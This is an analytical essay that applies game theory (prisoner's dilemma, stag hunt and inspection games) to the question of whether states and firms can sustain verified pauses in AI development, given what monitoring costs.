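# Verification cost and the stability of AI restraint agreements between states and between firms

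## Restraint agreements and the costs of checking them

A restraint agreement is a treaty or pledge by which rivals limit something they would otherwise do, such as building missiles or training larger AI models. Every party gains if all of them comply, but each may gain more by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. Checking compliance can remove that temptation, but it costs money, takes time and exposes things the parties would rather hide. Scholars disagree about how often these drawbacks cause agreements to collapse.

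Suppose the United States and China agree to pause the training of AI models stronger than the ones they already have. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The real governments are planning a channel for reporting AI incidents, not a pause, according to the American broadcaster VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Satellites can show each government where the other's large data centres are, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' requests, which the pause would allow, or training a model it would forbid.

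### Why both sides race

Each government has four possible payoffs. T is what it gets from cheating while the rival complies and does not respond. C is what it gets when both restrain themselves, R when both race, and S when it restrains itself while the rival cheats. Let T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters for now. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

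| | B pauses | B trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A trains in secret** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by training in secret. If B trains in secret, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by training in secret. Whatever B does, A does better by training in secret. B has the same payoffs, so both train in secret and get 1, when both could have had 3 by pausing. Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Training in secret is an equilibrium when both sides do it, but mutual pausing is not, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by training in secret.

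This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it. A government would gain 2 by cheating if it were certain that its rival would comply, but only 1 if it expected the rival to cheat as well.

Much of the formal work on AI rivalry starts from this game. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries with T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1 and S = 0.6, the same order as above. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round in which the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result with one equation, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure for as long as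 its rival continues. The equation nearly assumes its conclusion. It has no term for an accident that would ruin both countries, and fear of such an accident is the main reason anyone proposes a pause.

### When trust is enough

A government that races alone, and in a hurry, might lose control of the system it builds. If this accident risk lowers T from 5 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, A prefers pausing (3) to racing (2) when B pauses, but still prefers racing (1) to pausing (0) when B races. The game then has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both governments prefer mutual restraint.

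This is a stag hunt, named after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. A side that trusts its rival to pause does better by pausing too, but it may race if it fears the rival will. If A assigns probability p to B pausing, A's expected payoff is 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so A does better by pausing when p is above one half.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses this reasoning to make a case for inexpensive verification. It argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt (it uses the term "trust dilemma"), that the trust needed for cooperation is never certain, and that because a race would be so dangerous, checks could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation. The first two steps are sound if the game is the right model. The third also depends on how much worse off a government would be for cheating. If T, the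 payoff from racing while the other side restrains, rises from 2 to 2.9 and nothing else changes, mutual restraint is still three times as good as mutual racing, but p, the probability that the other side restrains, must now exceed 0.91. A government that would be only slightly worse off for cheating therefore needs nearly complete assurance before it will risk the zero payoff from restraining alone.

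Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how leaders weigh catastrophe against victory. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives the calculation. Let W be the value of winning with a system under control, D the harm of losing control, q the chance that the winner loses control, and zero the value of nobody building anything. A lone racer's expected value is (1 − q)W − qD. When q exceeds W/(W + D), this is negative and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. For a leader who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and the essay points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 per cent or more.

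But Gan assumes a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe for a lone racer and still gets a prisoner's dilemma, because of a second assumption that a government values strategic control four times as much as survival apart from control. If the risk is above 34 per cent and nothing else in the formulas changes, T drops below C. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides either value. So the two camps disagree largely about quantities that nobody has measured, and people's intuitions about them differ widely. In a 2024 passage that the essay quotes, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought no treaty would hold because "breakout", in which one side cheats in secret and gains a decisive lead before the other can respond, was too easy. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish racer. If she is right even when the rival is racing,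 then S is higher than R and a sensible government would pause without any agreement.

The two governments may also have different payoffs. If A has the stag hunt payoffs (T = 2) and B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 5), B races whatever A does, and A races too because it can see that B will. The game is a stag hunt only if both governments are frightened, and each has to know that the other is. The record on that is discouraging. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the paper that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

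Verification therefore has to do different things in the two games. In a stag hunt it has to reassure the parties, and a government that already wants to comply will welcome an honest inspection. In a prisoner's dilemma it has to change the payoffs, by making a cheater likely enough to be caught, and to suffer for it, that the cheater can no longer expect a payoff of 5.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

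The term "verification" is used loosely for three activities, and an agreement can do one of them well and fail at another. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does. Verification is judging, from that information and the party's own declarations, whether the party complies. Enforcement is what the other parties do if they judge that it does not.

In the AI case, monitoring might be a meter on a data centre's power line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes measuring power, heat and network traffic. Verification happens when an analyst concludes from the meter readings that the load does not fit the declared customer traffic, and enforcement happens when the rival government restarts its own training in response.

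*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, warns that verification cannot replace enforcement. It also says that verification of arms treaties must detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who expected to gain even if caught. He developed this argument in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) revisits in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* Iklé thought the injured party would often only restore the military position that would have existed without the treaty, so a cheater could see a violation as a bet on the terms "heads you lose, tails we're even".

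In the payoffs above, restoration gives a caught cheater R. With R = 1 and C = 3, the cheater ends up 2 worse off than if it had kept the agreement. Iklé's pessimism fits a government that sees little difference between C and R, and so would not much mind the race. He wanted such a government to face punishment beyond restoration, but he doubted that injured democracies would bear the burden of imposing it.

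### Three kinds of cost

People who disagree about whether verification is too expensive are often pricing different things.

The resource cost is the money, staff and equipment that verification uses, including what the inspected party spends on being inspected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology form of verification in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that no chips can be removed unseen. This requires no new technology, but it does require a great many visits if the agreement is to cover most of the world's compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's plan aims at declarations and retrofits for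 about 99 per cent of that compute.

The disclosure cost is the harm to an inspected party when checking reveals secrets beyond whether it complied. One way to confirm that a data centre ran what it declared is to rerun part of the work and compare the results. Whoever does this has to handle the code and data, so Scher and Thiergart would have it done only in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Friedman, a critic of the whole scheme, adds that the other side may use inspections to gather military intelligence.

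The error cost is the harm from false alarms, missed violations and late findings. An accusation can do damage even when nobody settles whether it was true. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to build support for the charge. Roberts writes that many allies concluded the United States could not keep its evidence straight, and such doubts made it harder to assemble coalitions against other violators. Late findings are a less obvious kind of error. In one of Gan's examples, a country starts cheating a year into a two-year pause and catches up with the leader in 8.6 months. If an inspectorate discovers the cheating after ten months, its finding is correct but comes too late to protect the leader's advantage.

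Parties can often reduce one burden of verification by accepting more of another. Physical access to data centres can substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet, which saves years of research but reveals more. A secure chip that reports its own location could reveal little more than which region it is in, but someone has to design it and make it secure against a hostile government. Checks that use few resources and reveal little tend to miss more. It is therefore hard to assess a claim about how burdensome verification is without knowing which burdens it includes. Gan's model includes resources but omits disclosure, which may matter far more to a defence ministry.

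### States, firms and the two-level problem

The parties to a restraint agreement may be states, blocs of states, or firms. No court can compel states to comply. If one cheats, the others must enforce the agreement themselves, at their own expense, and states that the breach does not threaten may not bother. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach of it. Firms are subject to a government that can demand their records, send in inspectors, fine them, and turn a voluntary pledge into law. It can also forbid competitors to agree on restraint at all, as it does with cartels.

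In AI, rivalry between states makes rivalry between firms harder to restrain. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that competition prevents companies from slowing down and countries from imposing restraint. A law could solve the firms' problem, but the government that would have to pass it is worried about foreign competition. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026: "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause."

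Taken literally, Bessent's reason fits a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would race even if China paused. If he meant it, credible evidence of a Chinese pause should change his mind, which would make verification valuable.

He may not have meant it so literally, and others have promoted the fear he voiced. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how technology executives and investors pressed the Chinese threat on Washington. One of them, Alexandr Wang, told the new president in a message that "America Must Win the AI War". A firm that wants no rules at home has a motive to say that China will never accept any, so its claim is poor evidence about what Beijing would do, though it may still be true.

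### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that the cost of verification decides whether restraint lasts. In the worked numbers, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each party and the race is worth 1, so each would give up at most 2 to be able to check. If checks good enough to stop cheating cost more than that, in money, secrets and mistakes together, the parties do better to race and the agreement fails, even if both sincerely wanted it. Gan derives a result of this form for resource costs alone. People who design verification tools tend to hold a milder version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, and that verification could therefore be crucial. Evidence against the strong claim would include agreements that collapsed although checking cost little, and agreements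 that lasted although checking was too costly for anyone to do.

There are at least three other answers. One is that the outcome depends on the stakes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that once states fear an uncontrolled superintelligence enough, a moratorium is in each one's own interest, though missing verification remains a practical obstacle. Another is that the outcome depends on secrecy, since any inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to strike. This is roughly why the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare. The third, Iklé's, is that the outcome depends on enforcement, because even near-certain detection will not deter a government that believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

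## Game theory: how much monitoring deters secret cheating, and when it costs too much

Iklé doubted that detection would stop a cheater who could live with the consequences. Game theorists have tried to work out how likely detection has to be to deter cheating, given a particular consequence. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspection.

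A restraint agreement has to meet two conditions. Under the deterrence condition, the chance and consequence of being caught must make cheating worth no more than complying. Under the participation condition, each party must gain more from the agreement, after paying for verification, than it would get from the race. More monitoring makes the deterrence condition easier to meet and the participation condition harder, so an agreement can fail from too little monitoring or too much.

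### One visit, one chance to cheat

Suppose an inspector decides whether to visit a site while the party running it decides whether to cheat there. The party gains g = 2 from an undetected violation and loses f = 8 from a detected one. A visit costs the inspector c = 1 and always exposes a violation. The inspector loses d = 10 if a violation is missed. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first.

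| | Party complies | Party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here. If the party is certain to comply, the inspector saves 1 by staying away. But if the inspector is certain to stay away, the party gains 2 by cheating. Cheating makes a visit worthwhile, and if the inspector visits, the party does better to comply. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

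Let x be the probability that the inspector visits. A party expects 2(1 − x) − 8x if it cheats and 0 if it complies, so it is indifferent when x = 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. In general the inspection rate is g/(g + f), where g is the party's gain from undetected cheating and f is its loss if caught. Let y be the probability that the party cheats. The inspector loses 1 by visiting and expects to lose 10y by staying away, so it is indifferent when y = 1/10. In general the cheating rate is c/d, where c is the inspector's loss from a visit and d is its loss from undetected cheating.

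If the cost of a visit doubles to 2, the cheating rate doubles to 0.2 and the inspection rate stays at 0.2. Inspections don't become less frequent because their rate has to keep the party indifferent between cheating and complying, and the party's gains and losses have not changed. Cheating rises because the inspector must also be indifferent between visiting and not visiting, and a visit that costs twice as much is worth making only if it is twice as likely to find cheating.

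Raising the punishment f from 8 to 18 halves the inspection rate, from 0.2 to 0.1, but surprisingly leaves the cheating rate at 0.1. The inspector saves on visits but loses exactly as much by missing more violations.

Avenhaus applied a close variant of this game to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In his model, the inspection rate should equal the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare-dodging should equal the cost of checking a passenger divided by the fine. A bigger fine does reduce dodging in this version, because the inspecting side keeps the money. Fines should then exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's actual inspection rate was close to the formula's, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines were bringing in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could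 check tickets. The formula assumes that inspections come without warning, so it does not fit an arms inspectorate that announces its visits weeks ahead.

With the previous section's payoffs, a party gains 2 by cheating undetected and loses 2 if it is caught and the only consequence is a return to the race. The inspection rate would therefore have to be one half to deter cheating. The table's penalty of 8 would require a much harsher punishment than a return to the race.

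### Why an inspectorate gains by binding itself

Cheating occurs in this game only because the inspector is tempted to skip visits to save their cost. In Avenhaus's arms control version, inspections cost the inspector nothing, and the inspected party complies once the probability of detection exceeds g/(g + f). An inspector that pays for its visits can get the same result if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance.

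If the inspector commits to visiting with probability 0.2 or slightly more, the party gains nothing by cheating, so it complies. The inspector's expected loss is then 0.2, all from visits, because there are no violations to miss. Without the commitment, the inspector visits just as often, but its expected loss is 1, the sum of 0.2 for visits and 0.8 for missed violations.

The game in the table is a simplified version of one that Melvin Dresher analysed at RAND in 1962. Michael Maschler added commitment in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that the inspected party complies when the inspector commits to the equilibrium inspection rate, for every two-by-two game of this kind in which the inspector prefers compliance at that rate. A party facing a rate of exactly 0.2 is indifferent between complying and cheating, but the inspector could raise the rate slightly and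 make cheating strictly worse, so compliance is the only response consistent with equilibrium.

Commitment also raises the most a visit can cost and still be worthwhile. In the original game, an inspector facing certain cheating would visit only if a visit cost less than the 10 it saves. Above that cost, the inspector never visits and the party always cheats. An inspector that can commit visits only one time in five and avoids a certain loss of 10, so inspection is worthwhile even if each visit costs up to 50.

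A commitment to keep inspecting is hard to sustain once it works. If the inspected party believes the announcement and complies, every visit finds no violation, and a finance ministry will ask why the visits continue. If the party expects the ministry to get them stopped, the commitment was never credible. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency and a public randomising device, such as a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability, to decide each period whether the inspector goes. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also start from safeguards procedures that the inspector announces to the inspected party in advance, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the party then complies.

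Their conclusion fits experience better than a game in which a tenth of parties cheat. In practice, inspected parties choose to comply "in the vast majority of cases", according to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty. Officials and political scientists often complain that game theorists assume bad faith in states that have freely ratified a treaty. Avenhaus answers that analysts can show compliance is stable only by working out what would happen if a party did not comply.

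### A year's worth of visits

Dresher's own problem was harder than the single-visit case. His inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count the visits as they happen. After the last visit, the party can cheat safely.

Von Stengel's formula gives a would-be cheater's expected payoff when both sides play optimally, as a share of the gain from certain success. This example covers twelve months, allows at most one violation, and uses the same penalty of four times the gain (8 against 2).

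| Visits in the year | Cheater's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 1% |

With a single visit, the inspector's best plan is to save it for December with probability 5/16 and to use it in each earlier month with probability 1/16. If the inspector can commit to this plan, the party complies until the visit is used. The 69 per cent is then the probability that the visit comes before December, leaving the party free to cheat afterwards. Six visits, rather than twelve, are enough to remove nearly all the temptation, and the first four provide most of the benefit.

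Von Stengel extends the game to several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best inspection schedule is the same however many thefts have already succeeded, so the inspector also does not need to know what it has missed. This condition is demanding. If the theft that completes the bomb is worth 100 times as much as an earlier one, its penalty must also be 100 times as large.

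The cheater's gain can also grow as a violation continues, and then the timing of inspections matters as well as their number. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1972 safeguards rules aim to deter violations by "the risk of early detection", which *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) adopts as the inspectorate's main objective. In a model by Avenhaus, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds a violation, and the cheater's gain grows every month until then. If the penalty exceeds a full year's gain, the annual inspection is enough, and extra visits would only add false alarms. More frequent inspection can make up for a weaker penalty, because adding one reliable visit halfway through the year cuts the longest undetected violation to six months, and a penalty of half a year's gain is then enough.

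### When the rivals are each other's police

In the inspection game, the penalty for cheating is a fixed input. Between rival states, the main penalty is the loss of future cooperation when the agreement ends, and its size depends on how much the cheater cares about the future.

Let δ be the weight a party puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the rivalry will end or change fundamentally before next year. Suppose that cheating in any year is detected with probability p, and that detection ends the agreement permanently.

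A party that cheats for one year gains T − C at once. If the rival finds out, the cheater loses C − R in every later year, a stream worth δ(C − R)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × δ(C − R)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − C

Solving for p gives the smallest chance of detection that deters:

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / (δ(C − R))

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.9, the cheater gains 2 now and risks a loss of 18, so an annual detection probability of about 0.11 is enough to deter cheating. The required probability rises to 0.25 at δ = 0.8 and to 1 at δ = 0.5. A party with a δ below 0.5 will cheat even if detection is certain.

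Iklé's pessimism therefore needs qualifying. A single year back in the race is a weak punishment for cheating, but the punishment is strong if the parties would otherwise expect many years of cooperation. His argument still applies to a government that discounts the future heavily, or that expects one successful violation to decide the contest.

### What happens when monitoring has a price

The analysis so far has assumed that monitoring is free. Let κ be the price of one inspection thorough enough to find any violation, and suppose inspections occur at random with probability p a year. Each party then pays an average of κp a year. The calculation below uses invented payoffs to illustrate how the price of monitoring can end an agreement.

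The fee does two things. It makes the agreement less attractive to join, as one would expect. It also weakens deterrence, because a party that values the agreement less has less to lose when the agreement ends. Mutual restraint is now worth C − κp a year, so the deterrence condition becomes:

p × δ(C − κp − R)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − C

Raising p increases the chance of detection and shrinks the reward at stake. The left side grows with p at first, peaks when the fee κp equals half of C − R, and then falls. If even the peak is too low, no amount of monitoring will deter. Substituting the peak into the condition gives the highest price at which restraint can survive:

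κ ≤ δ(C − R)² / (4(1 − δ)(T − C))

With the same payoffs, the limit is 4.5 when δ = 0.9 and 2 when δ = 0.8. The next table shows the least monitoring needed to deter cheating at each price when δ = 0.9. The gain from cooperation is 2 a year before fees.

| Price of an inspection (κ) | Inspections needed per year (p) | Average yearly fee | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.00 |
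| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4.5 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | none suffices | | |

The agreement fails abruptly as inspections become more expensive. At a price of 4.5 per inspection, each party still keeps half of what cooperation offers, but just above that price the agreement is impossible. Checking only whether the parties are better off inside the agreement than outside would miss this limit. That participation condition alone would allow fees of up to 2 a year. At the detection rate that suffices when monitoring is free, an inspection could then cost as much as 18, four times the true limit.

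The limit of 4.5 on the cost of an inspection is still more than twice the yearly gain from cooperation, because the parties need an inspection only about once every four and a half years.

The formula for the highest affordable price of an inspection needs a correction when the parties are impatient. At that price, the required inspection probability p is exactly double the one that would deter cheating if monitoring were free. With δ = 0.6, the free-monitoring probability is 0.67, so p would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The best the parties can do is inspect every year, and the highest price they can afford is then 0.67, not the 0.75 the formula gives.

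These numbers depend on several assumptions. Both parties are assumed to have the same payoffs, and the fee is assumed to rise in proportion to the probability of detection, although the last few hidden sites may be far more expensive to check than the first. A cheater is assumed to keep paying the fee until its rival catches it. The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms, that nobody disputes a finding, and that inspection reveals only whether the party complied. The most doubtful assumption for AI is that an undetected violation brings one year's gain and has no effect in later years. A model trained in secret would still exist the following year. Gan's model of an AI pause, which has a broadly similar cost limit, replaces this assumption with a response window that shrinks as compute grows.

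The parties could afford more expensive inspections if a caught cheater faced punishment beyond a return to the race. Suppose other governments impose sanctions that lower a caught cheater's payoff by 6, and the parties bear none of the cost of imposing them. With δ = 0.9, the highest affordable price of an inspection rises from 4.5 to 8. Stronger enforcement can therefore partly substitute for cheaper verification, and whether an agreement is affordable depends on enforcement as well as the cost of verification.

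### Who pays to look when everyone seems to comply?

In the calculation above, inspections happen because the agreement provides for them. Suppose instead that each party decides privately whether to monitor its rival, and that both plan to comply unless they find a violation, and then to race forever. Each is then certain that the other is complying, so monitoring costs money and can only confirm what it already believes. Neither party monitors, so each can cheat undetected, and the plan to comply collapses.

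In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004), a player can see exactly what another player did, at a cost, but nobody can tell whether it looked. Players therefore cannot punish one another for failing to monitor.

Having players occasionally cheat at random, so that there is something to find, is not enough to make them monitor one another. If every player always puts some probability on cheating, then cheating is always one of each player's best choices, whatever the others did before, so a player can cheat without looking and lose nothing. A player has a reason to look only if what it sees would change what it should do next. Miyagawa and his co-authors construct strategies in which this is true at some moments and players monitor only periodically, which keeps the average cost per period small.

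Their theorem is that sufficiently patient players can get payoffs arbitrarily close to those of full cooperation, however much a single observation costs. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Repeated games with observation costs* (2003), required observation costs to be small. *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2003) had reached a similar result for players who can make public announcements. States can make announcements whenever they like, but antitrust law may forbid competing firms to talk, so this condition matters more for firms.

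These theorems are consistent with a cost limit of 4.5 because they let patience rise as far as any given cost requires, and the limit rises with patience. In the same illustration, the limit is 9.5 at δ = 0.95 and 49.5 at δ = 0.99. In principle, no cost is too high if governments are patient enough. But a government with δ = 0.99 cares half as much about a payoff 69 years away as about the same payoff today, and it has to expect the same game to continue throughout. A one-in-ten chance each year that a new technology or a new leader will make the agreement irrelevant keeps δ at or below 0.9.

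The theorems also show only that cooperation is possible, not that rivals will achieve it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma however patient the players are. The strategies that Miyagawa and his colleagues construct are intricate and require players to depart deliberately from full cooperation now and then, which two defence ministries would probably not agree to. An inspectorate with its own budget and a published inspection rate is a simpler answer, since it inspects whether or not anyone expects it to find a violation. But keeping that budget when the inspectors find nothing would again be a problem.

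### Punishing the innocent

Real monitoring also produces false alarms. An inspector who makes the test more sensitive to catch more violations will usually accuse more honest parties as well. Catching more violations strengthens deterrence, but false accusations weaken it by making compliance less attractive. In the earlier example of a single inspection with g = 2 and f = 8, a detection probability of 0.2 was enough to deter cheating. If an honest party runs a one-in-ten risk of a false accusation that lowers its payoff by 3, complying is worth −0.3 instead of 0, and the required detection probability rises to 0.23.

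Avenhaus shows that some cheating returns even when inspection costs nothing, because false alarms hurt the inspector as well. An inspector that expects full compliance would rather not test, since a test would bring no benefit and might raise a false alarm. Commitment solves this problem too. The inspector announces how sensitive its test will be, and its best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate that still makes compliance as good as cheating for the inspected party.

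The problem is worse when the parties must punish each other and cannot tell cheating from bad luck. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) analyses this problem for a cartel whose firms have agreed to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has overproduced or that customers are buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed period and then resume their restraint.

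In the equilibrium that Green and Porter describe, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Firms fight these wars even though they know weak demand is the cause, because if low prices went unpunished, each firm could overproduce and blame the market. The cartel must set the trigger price and the length of the war so that the extra profit from a little overproduction equals the expected loss from the added risk of a war. The cartel usually also does better by holding output somewhat above the monopoly level between wars, which reduces the temptation to cheat and allows shorter or rarer wars.

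The same logic applies to the repeated game between states. Let δ = 0.9, let monitoring be free, and suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that permanently ends the agreement. The agreement would then last only twenty years on average, even if nobody cheated, and its value over the race falls from 20 to 13.8. Because a party has less to lose by cheating and may lose it even if it complies, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

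Temporary punishment is less wasteful if detection is good. If a violation sets off an alarm with probability 0.5, four years of racing after each alarm, followed by a return to restraint, are enough to deter cheating. The agreement is then worth 17.3 more than the race. Three years would not quite be enough.

Green and Porter argued that, if their model is right, repeated price wars may be what keeps a successful cartel together, although economists had often taken them as a sign that firms were trying and failing to form one. A suspension of inspections or a burst of rearmament may likewise be part of a working agreement, but an observer would need to see restraint resume before concluding this.

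The parallel with cartels has limits. An inspectorate can investigate an alarm and clear an innocent party, whereas Green and Porter's firms see only the price. A cartel can also end a price war without much lasting change to its members' positions, but four years of racing to build stronger AI would leave both sides with new systems and possibly different payoffs.

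## Models of the AI race: when verification matters and when it does not

The repeated game above takes its payoffs as given and determines how much inspection they can support. Models built for AI derive the payoffs from more basic quantities, such as how dangerous a hurried project is and how much the winner gains. Several of these models suggest that whether states race depends more on these stakes than on verification.

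### How bad must a catastrophe be before states pause?

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide once, at the same moment, whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, w, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
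- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how loosely a lead in capability translates into victory.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, written here as L, uses a safe win as its unit, so L = 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. The 15 per cent figure is the paper's own judgement, based partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster.

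If s is a state's own safety level (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and s′ is its rival's, the state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)L] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − w) − (1 − s′)L]

Racing also makes victory more likely. With σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. If the two states are otherwise equal, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

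In this model, a pause by both states only delays superintelligence, because one of them eventually builds it safely and collects the prize. A treaty under which nobody builds it would have different payoffs, and a state that expects its rival to win the prize after a pause might prefer that treaty.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states when the winner takes everything and σ = 0.1. Pausing becomes the better choice for a state once its confidence that its rival will pause reaches the value in the last column.

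| Cost of catastrophe (L) | World | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | no level suffices |
| 2 | Trust | 79% |
| 3 | Trust | 48% |
| 5 | Trust | 20% |
| 8 | Trust | 3% |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | none needed |

Roussel and colleagues call the region where both states race "Preemption". For equal states, it covers every L below about 1.6, and the game there is a prisoner's dilemma. The "Trust" region runs from 1.6 to 8.9, and the game there is a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", above 8.9, both states pause. A fourth region, "Subversion", occurs only when the states are unequal. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears an accident, and the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win.

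### What cheaper verification would change in each world

The paper leaves verification out of the model, but its formulas show where it could make a difference.

In Safe Harmony between equals, each state already has reason to show restraint, so the cost of verification would not change either state's choice.

Verification matters most in Trust. At L = 2, a state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to pause will race, but it would pause if inspections raised that estimate to 80 per cent. At L = 5, the same state would pause without any inspection. Higher stakes also make verification more valuable, because moving from a mutual race to a mutual pause gains each state 0.825 of a safe win at L = 5, compared with 0.375 at L = 2. So as leaders become more frightened, they need less assurance and can justify spending more on it. Verification cost can decide the outcome mainly near the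 lower edge of Trust, where leaders are only moderately worried.

In Preemption, a perfectly informed state still races, so verification helps only if a finding triggers a response. If inspections reveal cheating early enough for the rival to resume racing on equal terms, a detection probability of 24 per cent is enough to make cheating unprofitable at L = 1. At L = 0, where catastrophe is no worse than losing, the required probability is 72 per cent.

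Subversion is harder to prevent. With a gap of 0.2 and L = 2, the laggard would win only 12 per cent of the time if both states paused, but 38 per cent if it raced while the leader paused. Even if inspectors report the racing, the leader does better to keep pausing, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add its own 15 per cent accident risk. The leader's threat to resume racing is therefore not credible. Detection would help only if it led to some other penalty, such as sanctions, or if the leader offered the laggard something for not racing.

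The Trust world, where verification is most useful, disappears once the gap is wide enough. With the settings above, this happens when the leader would win more than 79 per cent of contests in which both states made the same choice. Changing other settings also shrinks it. Doubling σ to 0.2 narrows the range for equal states from 1.6–8.9 to about 0.8–2.2, because sprinting then adds less to a state's chance of victory. Reducing w to 0.7 moves the range to 0.8–5.9.

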